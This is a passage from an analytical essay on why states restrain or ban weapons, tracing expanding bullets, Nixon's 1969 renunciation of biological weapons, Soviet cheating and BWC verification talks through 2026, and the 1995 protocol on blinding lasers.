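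In the 1890s British soldiers found that their new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once. The munitions works at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded with a bullet that expanded when it entered the body. In 1898 members of Parliament asked whether the bullet broke the St Petersburg declaration. The government answered, correctly, that the dum-dum didn't explode, but it had more trouble answering the accusation that the bullet violated the spirit of the declaration.

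At the Hague conference of 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the bullet with a racist argument. He claimed that a wounded soldier in a "civilized" war would stop fighting, but a "savage" would keep charging. The argument may have been partly a pretext, because diplomatic correspondence suggests that Britain also wanted to use advanced weapons in European wars. The president of the commission handling the issue pointed out that the proposed ban resembled the language Britain had accepted in 1868. Other delegations were enthusiastic about the ban, partly because they expected it to affect mainly the British, and the conference adopted it. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban out of concern for its reputation, although some military officials still wanted the bullet.

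The wound was less novel than the outrage suggests. Finabel (2026), a European organization for cooperation between armies, notes that earlier bullets were usually made of soft lead and also tended to expand on impact. The delegates were therefore condemning an effect that ordinary bullets had long had, though the older guns were slower and newer hard-jacketed bullets had made cleaner wounds seem normal. Unlike their predecessors, the delegates could also judge the effect against the St Petersburg declaration.

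The ban on expanding bullets has also lasted for reasons other than a lack of use for them. Police forces and private gun owners regularly use them, while many states still forbid their armies to do so. In the United States, every new military bullet must pass a legal review. *Treaties or taboos?* (2025), an international relations conference paper, analyses this restraint as a taboo. Later rules in the same line prohibit weapons that injure people with fragments invisible to X-rays.

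Royse counted expanding bullets among the weapons that the Hague delegates could easily condemn because they were ineffective. That was true for most of the delegates but not for Britain, which had insisted on the dum-dum's value before the conference and gave it up anyway. Britain's decision is evidence for the contingent view, but limited evidence, because Britain lost little. Its soldiers still had rifles and ordinary bullets, and it's hard to think of a war in which the type of bullet would have changed the outcome.

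### Maas's survey of abandoned technologies

One case can't show how often such restraint occurs. Maas has been collecting examples and, in an online comment, put the total at about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment after development. They include decisions by a single state, coordinated decisions by several states, and restraint imposed by outsiders.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists technologies that were abandoned, delayed or neglected. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of an internet. Bureaucratic infighting delayed the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles. In England, people neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas argues that there has been more restraint than rational self-interest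 would predict, and often more than people at the time expected. If so, people's belief that a technology is inevitable is weak evidence that it will arrive.

Maas says that many of the candidates need much more analysis and that the ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. The survey also combines decisions against a technology with cases where people seem not to have thought of it. For example, weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a device for passing thread across a loom, until its introduction in 1733.

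The Tokugawa shoguns deliberately restricted firearms in Japan, for 250 years by Maas's account. But Japan had few foreign enemies in those years, and it rearmed with modern weapons after American warships arrived in 1853. Dafoe's thesis predicts this pattern, because a country can keep an uncompetitive arrangement until it faces competition.

The research group AI Impacts keeps a smaller list of technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but held back from because of harm to others. The list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, was last changed in 2023 and marks only three cases as investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and attributes the restraint to opposition from scientists and environmental groups,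 which has inhibited experiments. None of the three is a weapon, so they are weak evidence of what states do when a rival could use the technology to defeat them.

In a more recent essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas defends the use of evidence from premodern societies, which often developed along surprising technological paths. A determinist can reply that these were not true technological civilizations, so their choices reveal little about modern ones. Maas considers several ways to draw that line and finds them all unsatisfactory. If a civilization is defined as a society with certain technologies, the claim that all civilizations converge on those technologies is circular. Survival is also a poor criterion, because some powerful states fell to rivals who lacked their technology.

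The most serious version of the reply concerns the industrial revolution. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism created an "economic force field" that made technological change more systematic than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that agrarian societies were not static, and that scholars disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Without an agreed cause, nobody can say which earlier technologies led to it.

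Maas is right that old cases shouldn't be excluded just because they are old. They show that complex societies can work in more ways than we might assume. Cahokia, a Native American city near the Mississippi, developed a complex hierarchy without writing. But it had no literate neighbours to compete with, so it doesn't test Dafoe's thesis. A stronger counterexample would be a society that kept to an unusual path for a long time despite pressure from better-equipped rivals. Maas accepts that competition can play a large role in the history of technology and leaves the subject for future essays.

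### Signs to look for in a new case

On the contingent view, the prospects for banning a new technology depend on who is campaigning against it, which existing prohibition they can build on, and how close armies are to having a usable version. A ban should be most likely shortly before armies reach that point, and less likely once budgets and careers depend on the weapon.

Under the contingent view, but not the structural view, similar states can choose differently, and an established ban should survive at least some increase in the weapon's usefulness. The contingent view would be undermined if similar weapons had the same outcome with and without campaigns, or if bans regularly collapsed as soon as the weapons became valuable. It is less useful for forecasting than the structural view because it can't be used to predict who will campaign or whether they will succeed.

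### Whether norms form only where they are cheap

A defender of the structural view can accept all of this history and still argue that norms take hold only when armies have little to lose. There is good evidence for this. Percy and Renic concede that conditions for a ban are best when a weapon has little utility, and Price found that gas was easier to restrict in 1899 because the delegates assumed it wasn't essential.

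Even the conditions that Maas thinks helped past unilateral restraint are mostly structural. They include a long development process with uncertain benefits and no profitable uses along the way, and control of the technology by a single institution. Only public aversion is clearly about norms. Maas considers all of these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

The reply explains why norms begin better than it explains why they last. If states kept the ban on gas only because they gave up nothing by it, the ban should have ended when armies found gas worth using in the First World War. The ban on expanding bullets also persists, although police forces find the bullets useful. A defender of the structural view can still argue that fear of retaliation preserved the ban on gas. The best structural explanation for the ban on expanding bullets is that armies have adequate substitutes. The hardest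 test for the structural view would be a state that refrains from using a valuable weapon, with no good substitute, against an enemy who can't retaliate in kind. Tannenwald's cases come closest to this, which is why the dispute over them matters.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth take a middle position. In their model, arms control works best when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to political or military stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check on each other, and how many of them have to agree.

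The model accounts for several patterns that neither military value nor moral disgust explains alone. Complete bans have usually done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because everyone can tell when a state has broken a complete ban. The Cold War missile treaties had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Legal status seems to matter little. States have broken binding treaties in wartime, yet they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which has coordinated export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985.

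Scharre and Lamberth include moral norms in this model but think fear of reprisal matters more during war. One of their examples suggests the two are hard to separate. In the First World War, German troops carried a bayonet with a saw-toothed edge for cutting wood, which reportedly caused terrible wounds. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French soldiers were torturing and killing any German they found with one. Fear of reprisal explains the withdrawal, but the reprisals happened because enemy soldiers found this bayonet more disgusting than others.

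The model has no scale for horribleness and no way to weigh it against military value, so after a ban has succeeded, anyone can easily say that the horror must have outweighed the usefulness. The model is therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting outcomes. It also treats horribleness mainly as something states perceive in a weapon, although the history of poison and bullets shows that earlier rules and deliberate campaigns help create that perception. Campaigners can influence how horrible a weapon seems and how clearly a treaty is worded, but they have much less control over how many countries can build the weapon or how easily it can be hidden.

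## Were the renounced weapons useless? Biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons for more than 25 years when Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969. If American planners thought the weapons were useless in war, the structural view explains his decision, and the influence of presidents or campaigners explains little. But that view isn't enough to explain it if they thought the weapons worked, because Nixon didn't wait for any rival to do the same and had no reliable way of checking whether one did.

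By 1969, Army trials had shown that biological weapons could work on a very large scale, but most of the officials who advised Nixon doubted that a country with nuclear weapons needed them.

### The American arsenal

A biological weapon spreads either a living microbe that causes disease or a toxin, a poison made by a living thing. The American programme began in 1942 and was centred at Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Maryland. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker described its growth in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked the United States for 500,000 anthrax bombs so that Britain could retaliate if Hitler attacked it with germs. The Americans built a huge plant in Indiana, but the war ended before it was ready. In 1953 they built another at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.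 By the late 1960s the Army was storing munitions at Pine Bluff that held seven agents: two lethal bacteria, three microbes that would leave people too ill to fight, and two toxins.

In 1964 the United States ran 20 night trials in the Pacific, with caged monkeys on boats as the targets. Tucker takes the results as proof that a biological attack on a whole city was feasible. He also writes that extensive trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in many kinds of weather.

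Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against the programme from inside and outside government, remembers that the armed services were not impressed. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he explained that Fort Detrick could develop a weapon but had great trouble getting any of the services to buy it. An air force planner wants to know how many aircraft to send, but for most agents nobody knew how large a dose would make a person ill. Meselson doubted that any biological weapon had ever completed the formal adoption process.

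That is hard to reconcile with the loaded munitions at Pine Bluff. The interview also contains slips, such as crediting Ronald Reagan with proposing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon signed, so it is weak evidence of what the services bought. Tucker and Meselson could still both be largely right, because a weapon can infect monkeys in a trial without giving commanders a reason to prefer it to their existing bombs.

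Another reason Regis called germs "exceedingly poor weapons" is that they are silent, invisible and slow, so they lack the display of force that makes an enemy surrender. Tucker replied that an invisible weapon may frighten people more, and that veterans of the 1991 Gulf War had described the threat of an Iraqi germ attack as one of the worst strains of the campaign. Tucker is right about fear, but Regis's point still holds for a commander who needs to stop an advancing army within hours.

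### The review of 1969

Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, started the process that ended the programme. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, because he expected criticism of them to grow. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of the declassified papers, traces much of that criticism to the Vietnam War, where American forces were using tear gas and herbicides. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas in Utah had also accidentally killed about 3,000 sheep. None of this involved germs, but the public heard about "chemical and biological warfare" as a single subject.

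Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May. The State Department Office of the Historian's index to the record, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, lists a series of memos about delays at the Pentagon, and Kissinger had to move the deadline to October. By then the UN General Assembly was about to debate the subject, and the American ambassador, Charles Yost, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if it still had no position.

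A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee had already recommended that summer that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed the recommendations in a letter to Kissinger on 22 October, and suggested publicizing the decision widely to overcome public cynicism about the government's policy.

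Kissinger's staff set out the choices for a meeting on 30 October in a top-secret paper, which the Office of the Historian has since published as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The government could keep the full arsenal, keep only the incapacitating agents, or keep only research, either on offence and defence or on defence alone. The staff reported general agreement on defensive research alone, which Laird's office had recommended. They thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might insist on keeping lethal agents as a possible deterrent and incapacitating agents to use against targets such as landing areas.

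The paper shows what the civilian officials who recommended giving up the weapons thought of them when they didn't expect the public to read their views. They called the idea of deterring or retaliating with germs "doubtful at best", and the weapons' effectiveness and controllability "admittedly questionable". They thought incapacitating agents were mainly useful for striking first at an "unsophisticated enemy". They also pointed out that the United States could quickly make agents for offensive use again if it kept its laboratories and had the existing plant ready.

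According to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019), participants at the meeting sent the paper back for changes. The changes included treating biological weapons, chemical weapons and the 1925 Geneva Protocol as separate issues, and explaining more clearly how offensive research differs from defensive research. The National Security Council discussed the revised paper on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later. His speechwriter William Safire recalled asking him whether the country should keep a few germ weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that the United States would never use them, and that if anyone used germs on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em."

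### Public reasons and private ones

Nixon told the public that biological weapons were unpredictable, might be impossible to control, and could cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". The trials had shown otherwise, and none of the diseases in the arsenal spread from person to person. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile countries could use biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to offset the American nuclear arsenal, and that Nixon was trying to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth the effort.

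If Tucker means that the government privately believed the opposite of what Nixon said, the talking points are evidence against his claim. In a paper that no foreign government was supposed to see, Kissinger's staff expressed the same doubts about whether the weapons could be controlled. The staff may have been mistaken, rather than deceitful, because they didn't know or understand the results of the trials.

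The fear of a cheap weapon did reach the White House, though. In 1963, Meselson visited Fort Detrick as a summer consultant to the government's new arms control agency, and a colonel there told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that because the United States could afford expensive strategic weapons, it should want all strategic weapons to stay expensive. He considered this argument irrefutable and later put it to Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard.

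Royse thought states restrict weapons that don't work, whereas Meselson wanted the United States to give up a weapon because it might work too well for everybody else. A defender of the structural view can accept Meselson's argument, since it is still about relative power. But the same argument was available to Lyndon Johnson's administration. Meselson wrote papers on the subject for the arms control agency. By his own account, they got little attention until West Germany asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored on its soil, which brought the topic before the secretaries of state and defense. Even then, the administration kept its germ weapons. American interests were much the same in 1969 as in 1964, but the criticism over Vietnam, the people in office and Meselson's access to them had changed.

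### Where another choice was open

By late October 1969 it would have been hard to save the lethal weapons. The State Department, Laird's office and the scientists all opposed them, and the Joint Chiefs were probably alone in supporting them. A different outcome was more realistic in the spring, before Laird asked for the review. A secretary of defense who took the Joint Chiefs' side could have let the programme continue, as it had under Johnson, or argued for keeping the incapacitating agents, which sounded humane and which the military still wanted.

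Nixon would probably have renounced germ weapons even if Meselson had not run into Kissinger on an airport ramp in Boston after the 1968 election, because Laird and the science advisers had their own reasons for reaching the same conclusion. Meselson, though, gives luck a large role. He and Kissinger had eaten lunch in the same Harvard building, and when they met at the airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers.

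Nixon kept chemical weapons, which the Pentagon considered more important, while facing the same critics in the same month. This is the clearest sign that military utility limited what he renounced. But the contrast also depended on a choice to treat the two kinds of weapon separately. Laird had told his staff during the summer that the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" lumped together two separate programmes, at a time when the Soviet Union was proposing to ban both kinds of weapon together. If American officials had gone on treating them as one subject, the military's attachment to chemical weapons might well have protected the biological ones too.

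The United States destroyed its biological stockpile over the next three years. Nixon turned part of Fort Detrick over to cancer research, and the government converted the Pine Bluff production plant, which Kissinger's staff had expected to stay ready, into a toxicology laboratory. These conversions moved buildings and scientists to civilian work, although the Army kept its defensive research at Fort Detrick.

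Wampler recounts that Senate hearings in 1975 revealed the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small collection of germs and toxins, enough to sicken or kill millions of people. Even though the government wanted to carry out the order, it took a Senate investigation to expose the breach.

### The toxin decision of February 1970

Nixon's announcement had not settled what to do about toxins, which come from living things but can sometimes be made by chemists. If toxins counted as chemical weapons, the Army could keep them. Michael Guhin, on Kissinger's staff, reported in December 1969 that the stock included 23,000 cartridges containing a lethal toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating one. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin deserved more research. Since they wanted to keep the programme, their low opinion of the other toxins is believable.

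According to Meselson, Nixon received a paper with three boxes to choose from. The State Department wanted to renounce all toxins. Laird wanted to keep the option of using toxins made by chemists, and Kissinger recommended this compromise. The Joint Chiefs wanted to renounce none. Meselson had also written a paper, and on the evening of the decision Kissinger made phone calls to try to find a copy. Nixon then chose to renounce all toxins, however they were made.

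Meselson's paper did not discuss whether toxins were useful in war. Its section on the president's authority and credibility borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial writer, who asked how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. The line was inaccurate, because Nixon had promised only not to use nerve gas first. Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was the only thing that mattered to Nixon.

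One person's paper seems to have changed the result here. Meselson is the only source for what Kissinger told him, but Nixon did decide against Kissinger's own recommendation, so something other than the official advice must have influenced him. However, Nixon had just given up anthrax, so he lost very little by giving up toxins as well. In Meselson's retelling, Kissinger's explanation ends with a crude remark that nobody cared about toxins anyway. This fits the idea that individuals matter most when the options are closely matched.

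### A treaty without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of "bacteriological methods of warfare" along with poison gas, but it let states make and store the weapons. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. Kissinger's staff noted that the United States could support the British draft only if it limited its own program to defensive research, so the decision to renounce the weapons unilaterally had to come first. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined ban on chemical and biological weapons in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

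Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents, and promise not to pass any of this on. They had nine months to destroy what they had or divert it to peaceful use. The ban covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, as did the option Nixon chose. The main prohibition does not mention use in war, because the Geneva Protocol already dealt with that, but the parties agreed in 1996 that the convention effectively rules out use too.

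Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers microbes that nobody had discovered in 1972, but compliance is very hard to check. A laboratory growing a dangerous microbe may be making a vaccine or a weapon, and the amount and the equipment may look much the same in both cases. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses where necessary to develop defences. An inspector would have had to judge what the scientists intended, but the convention provided for no inspectors.

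The United States accepted this because it had already decided to give up the weapons, and would have done so even if another country had refused to sign. A country that cheated therefore couldn't trick it into giving up anything it wanted. That allowed a treaty to exist in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspections would reveal too little about cheating and too much about everything else. Their theory covers bargains in which each side's restraint depends on the other's, and for the United States the convention wasn't really such a bargain.

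Meselson defends unverified treaties with an argument he heard from a Soviet diplomat who negotiated on chemical weapons. A committee usually decides whether a government will start a secret weapons programme, and someone from the foreign ministry will ask what happens if the other side finds out. Heads of state need to be able to believe each other, and a treaty makes it more damaging to be caught lying. The argument has some appeal, but the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and chose to lie about its own programme.

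### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In the early 1970s, just as it was joining the convention, it began a secret expansion that made its programme the largest of its kind in history. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that was supposed to develop drugs and vaccines for civilians. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a system of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people.

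In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory but couldn't prove it, and in the 1980s Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that interviewed the victims' families. In 1994 the team reported in *Science* that on one particular day most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city directly downwind of the military laboratory.

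A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and ordered an end to offensive work. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main Russian military laboratories.

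Wampler suggests that American conduct helped motivate the Soviet programme. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme claimed that germs could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and in 1975 Moscow learned about the stocks the CIA had kept. Suspicion probably played a part, but the 1975 revelations can't explain an expansion that had begun several years earlier. Nixon's message that the weapons were useless may have failed simply because Soviet officials knew how long the Americans had spent developing them.

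Leitenberg and Zilinskas give a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology could produce better weapons. Military money would also help Soviet biology recover from the decades in which the party had suppressed genetics. Like Meselson, Ovchinnikov was a well-connected biologist who took his argument to the top of his government and succeeded, though he argued for building more germ weapons rather than giving them up.

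The structural view does not easily explain why the United States and the Soviet Union acted so differently. Both had nuclear weapons that could do the same job as biological ones, and both joined the same treaty, but the United States destroyed its biological arsenal while the Soviet Union built a far larger one. If nuclear weapons made biological weapons redundant for the United States, they should have done the same for the Soviet Union.

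The two governments faced different conditions, however. Nixon's advisers were judging the weapons of the 1960s, before anyone could engineer genes, while Ovchinnikov was promoting weapons that had yet to be developed. The Soviet government could also hide a huge programme from its citizens far more easily than an American president could hide one from Congress and the press. A structural explanation can account for the difference between the two countries if it includes secrecy and domestic politics, but Dafoe's argument about military competition doesn't explain it.

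It doesn't easily explain what the United States did next, either. If competition punishes restraint, the Americans should have resumed making germ weapons once they learned about genetic engineering and Soviet cheating. Instead, they funded defensive research, some of it secret. The best structural explanation is again that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a Soviet germ attack. That is plausible, but it would also mean the United States never faced the hardest test of giving up a weapon, which is falling behind as a result.

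The norm against these weapons didn't stop Soviet leaders from wanting or building them, but it did lead them to hide the programme behind a drug company and invent a story about bad meat. Secrecy made the weapons less useful militarily, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. If the leaders had thought the norm meant nothing, they could have stayed out of the treaty and made their threats openly.

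Regis calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others carried on. Tucker finds this too harsh and thinks many more states would have wanted germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. South Africa did run a secret programme in the 1980s as a party to the convention, and Iraq ran one after signing but before ratifying. Nobody can count the programmes that never started, but Tucker's guess is reasonable, since any government that took the American arsenal as proof that germ weapons were worth having lost that proof after 1969.

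### Verification from 2001 to 2026

The revelations of the early 1990s persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. According to Wampler, the Bush administration said it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research and confidential business information.

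Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts almost exactly these obstacles. Vaynman and Volpe date biotechnology's entry into the dead zone from 1953, the year James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. Before then, relatively few people had the knowledge and equipment to make a germ weapon. In the following decades biology spread through medicine, farming and industry, and a visit to a fermentation plant became more likely to reveal a trade secret and less likely to prove anything about weapons.

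Meselson thinks the objection about trade secrets rested on a misunderstanding. He says that the American drug industry's association opposed inspections without asking the companies. Over lunch after the American withdrawal, Roy Vagelos of Merck, one of the largest drug firms, told him that "we would welcome verification". Vagelos's reasons were that a drug's price has little to do with how a factory makes it and that a company can sue anyone who copies its process. Meselson calls Vagelos Merck's chief executive, but Vagelos had retired in 1994 and was not speaking for the company.

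Vagelos would not have opened research laboratories to inspectors, so even if the industry had agreed with him, a small secret weapons project could easily have hidden in one. His remarks suggest that the United States could have accepted more factory visits than it did and that a better-informed lobby might have helped to save the protocol, but not that the protocol would have caught a careful cheat.

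Without inspectors, governments have to rely on their own intelligence services. In a report covered by Arms Control Today (2005), the American government accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme. It repeated the accusation in the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Russia denies it. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department also wrote in the 2025 report that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s and that nobody had verified its dismantling.

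Other countries have no neutral body to tell them whether to believe this. For chemical weapons, by contrast, the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that international inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections in China by 2024 and verified the end of its old chemical programme. For biological weapons, a state can only complain to the UN Security Council. Russia became the first to do so in 2022, when it accused the United States of running military laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down an investigation.

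Also in 2022, the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The opening day of the February 2026 session brought "few significant advances" but many small moves towards consensus, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily report by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of their draft, according to Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026).

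The agreed text on verification mostly lists possible topics for future discussion and does not say who would inspect what. The draft also proposes two new mechanisms, one to review advances in science and one to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, identifies export controls as one of the most contested issues. Some countries want easier access to biological technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help someone make a weapon. The dispute arises because biology has many civilian uses, which give countries a reason to demand access beyond making weapons.

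The group's last five-day session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. He also warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to build biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that he urged the delegates to agree on their report that week, so that a conference of all the parties could adopt it in 2027.

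At the August session the Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, had warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wondering whether to move the work to another forum, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice. That would mean investigating outbreaks that might be deliberate instead of searching laboratories for weapons production. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar retreat for technologies in the dead zone. Even that approach calls for caution, because outsiders took 15 years to establish where the anthrax at Sverdlovsk had come from.

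## Would different people have produced a different result? Blinding lasers

Nixon could give up germ weapons simply by announcing it, and most of his advisers already agreed with him. But a ban on blinding lasers needed the consent of every government at a conference. The United States had worked on such weapons for two decades and opposed any ban until about three weeks before the conference opened in September 1995.

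A laser is dangerous to the eye because the lens focuses visible and near-infrared light on the retina, which a strong beam can burn in a fraction of a second. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse by gathering more light. Armies have used lasers to measure distances since the mid-1960s. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, notes that the rangefinder on the American M1 tank works at a wavelength that can injure the retina. By the 1980s several armies were also developing lasers to aim at an enemy's gunsights, or at the eyes behind them.

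### Years of indifference

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck recounts that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care with new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly that year and the next, with as little success.

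The ICRC responded by holding four meetings between 1989 and 1991 with experts on lasers, eye injuries, the psychology of blindness and the law. At one meeting, they compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. But Peters reports that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and an estimated half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. A laser would therefore often blind someone who would otherwise have recovered. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) adds that an army would probably open fire on the blinded soldiers anyway.

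The last meeting included 37 government officials from 22 countries, who came in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but most wanted a new protocol to the CCW, though their governments were less keen. Many officials readily accepted that armies must spare civilians, but found it hard to believe that the law limited what an army could do to enemy soldiers during battle.

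A public outcry over landmines led France to ask in 1993 for a conference to review the CCW, which created an opening to address blinding lasers. Most governments didn't want another weapon to distract the delegates from mines. Doswald-Beck credits "persistent and intensive pressure" from Sweden for the clause that allowed the conference to consider a new protocol.

In September 1994 the ICRC summarized its evidence in an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, a clear example of grafting. The World Medical Association, veterans' groups and organizations for the blind joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 states supported a protocol. France and Britain had reservations about the wording, but only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Because the conference was likely to require consensus,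 the US objection alone could have blocked it.

### The Pentagon changes its mind

American military lawyers concluded in 1988 that deliberately blinding an enemy soldier was lawful. In February 1995, President Clinton gave a different reason for opposing negotiations, telling three members of Congress that lasers would divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the three were among the leading campaigners against landmines.

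Two laser weapons then nearly reached the market. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. The company promised in its sales leaflet that the weapon would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and claimed that it could injure an unprotected eye two to three kilometres away. The American weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 42-pound device mounted on a rifle. Officially it was for disrupting optical equipment, but the Army's lawyers wrote that it could cause permanent blindness at up to a kilometre. Doswald-Beck thinks these weapons helped the campaign, because governments could no longer believe that blinding lasers were decades away.

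Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) made the American programmes a political problem in May. It named ten of them, although an assistant secretary of defense had told Congress in March there were only two systems. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress asked the defense secretary, William Perry, to prohibit blinding. The Christian Science Monitor's *Laser Warfare's Blinding Effect* brought the comparison with gas to American readers in August, while Perry was deciding.

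There had been doubts inside the armed forces too. When the Marines took experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, refused to let them use the lasers to dazzle anyone.

On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units. The next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and announced support for an international ban. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had chosen this wording to protect the LCMS and every other existing programme. It had good reason to, because a 1994 Army legal memo had already argued that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the LCMS.

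But on 5 October Perry's deputy, John White, ordered the Army to stop the LCMS as well. The Army had spent about $23 million on it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, and the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995) described the Army's compliance as reluctant. So the Pentagon's civilian leaders gave up a weapon that their own wording would arguably have allowed them to keep, which is hard to explain if the new policy was only for show.

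### What Protocol IV says

The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. Nobody knew whether China would support a protocol until the next day, when its delegate agreed to negotiate. Because landmines were the main business, the chairman of the laser committee set aside only four half-day sessions.

Article 1 closely follows Perry's policy. It bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several. The rule protects the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted a weapon that could also jam a camera. The Americans thought the ban applied even if blinding was only one of several functions, and the ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American reading into the text.

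The same article forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. The transfer ban was still in doubt on 3 October, two days before the committee finished its work. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four refused, arguing that a production ban would require verification, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. A state may therefore build and store blinding lasers without breaking the protocol. The protocol is the kind of rule about behaviour that Vaynman and Volpe recommend for the dead zone.

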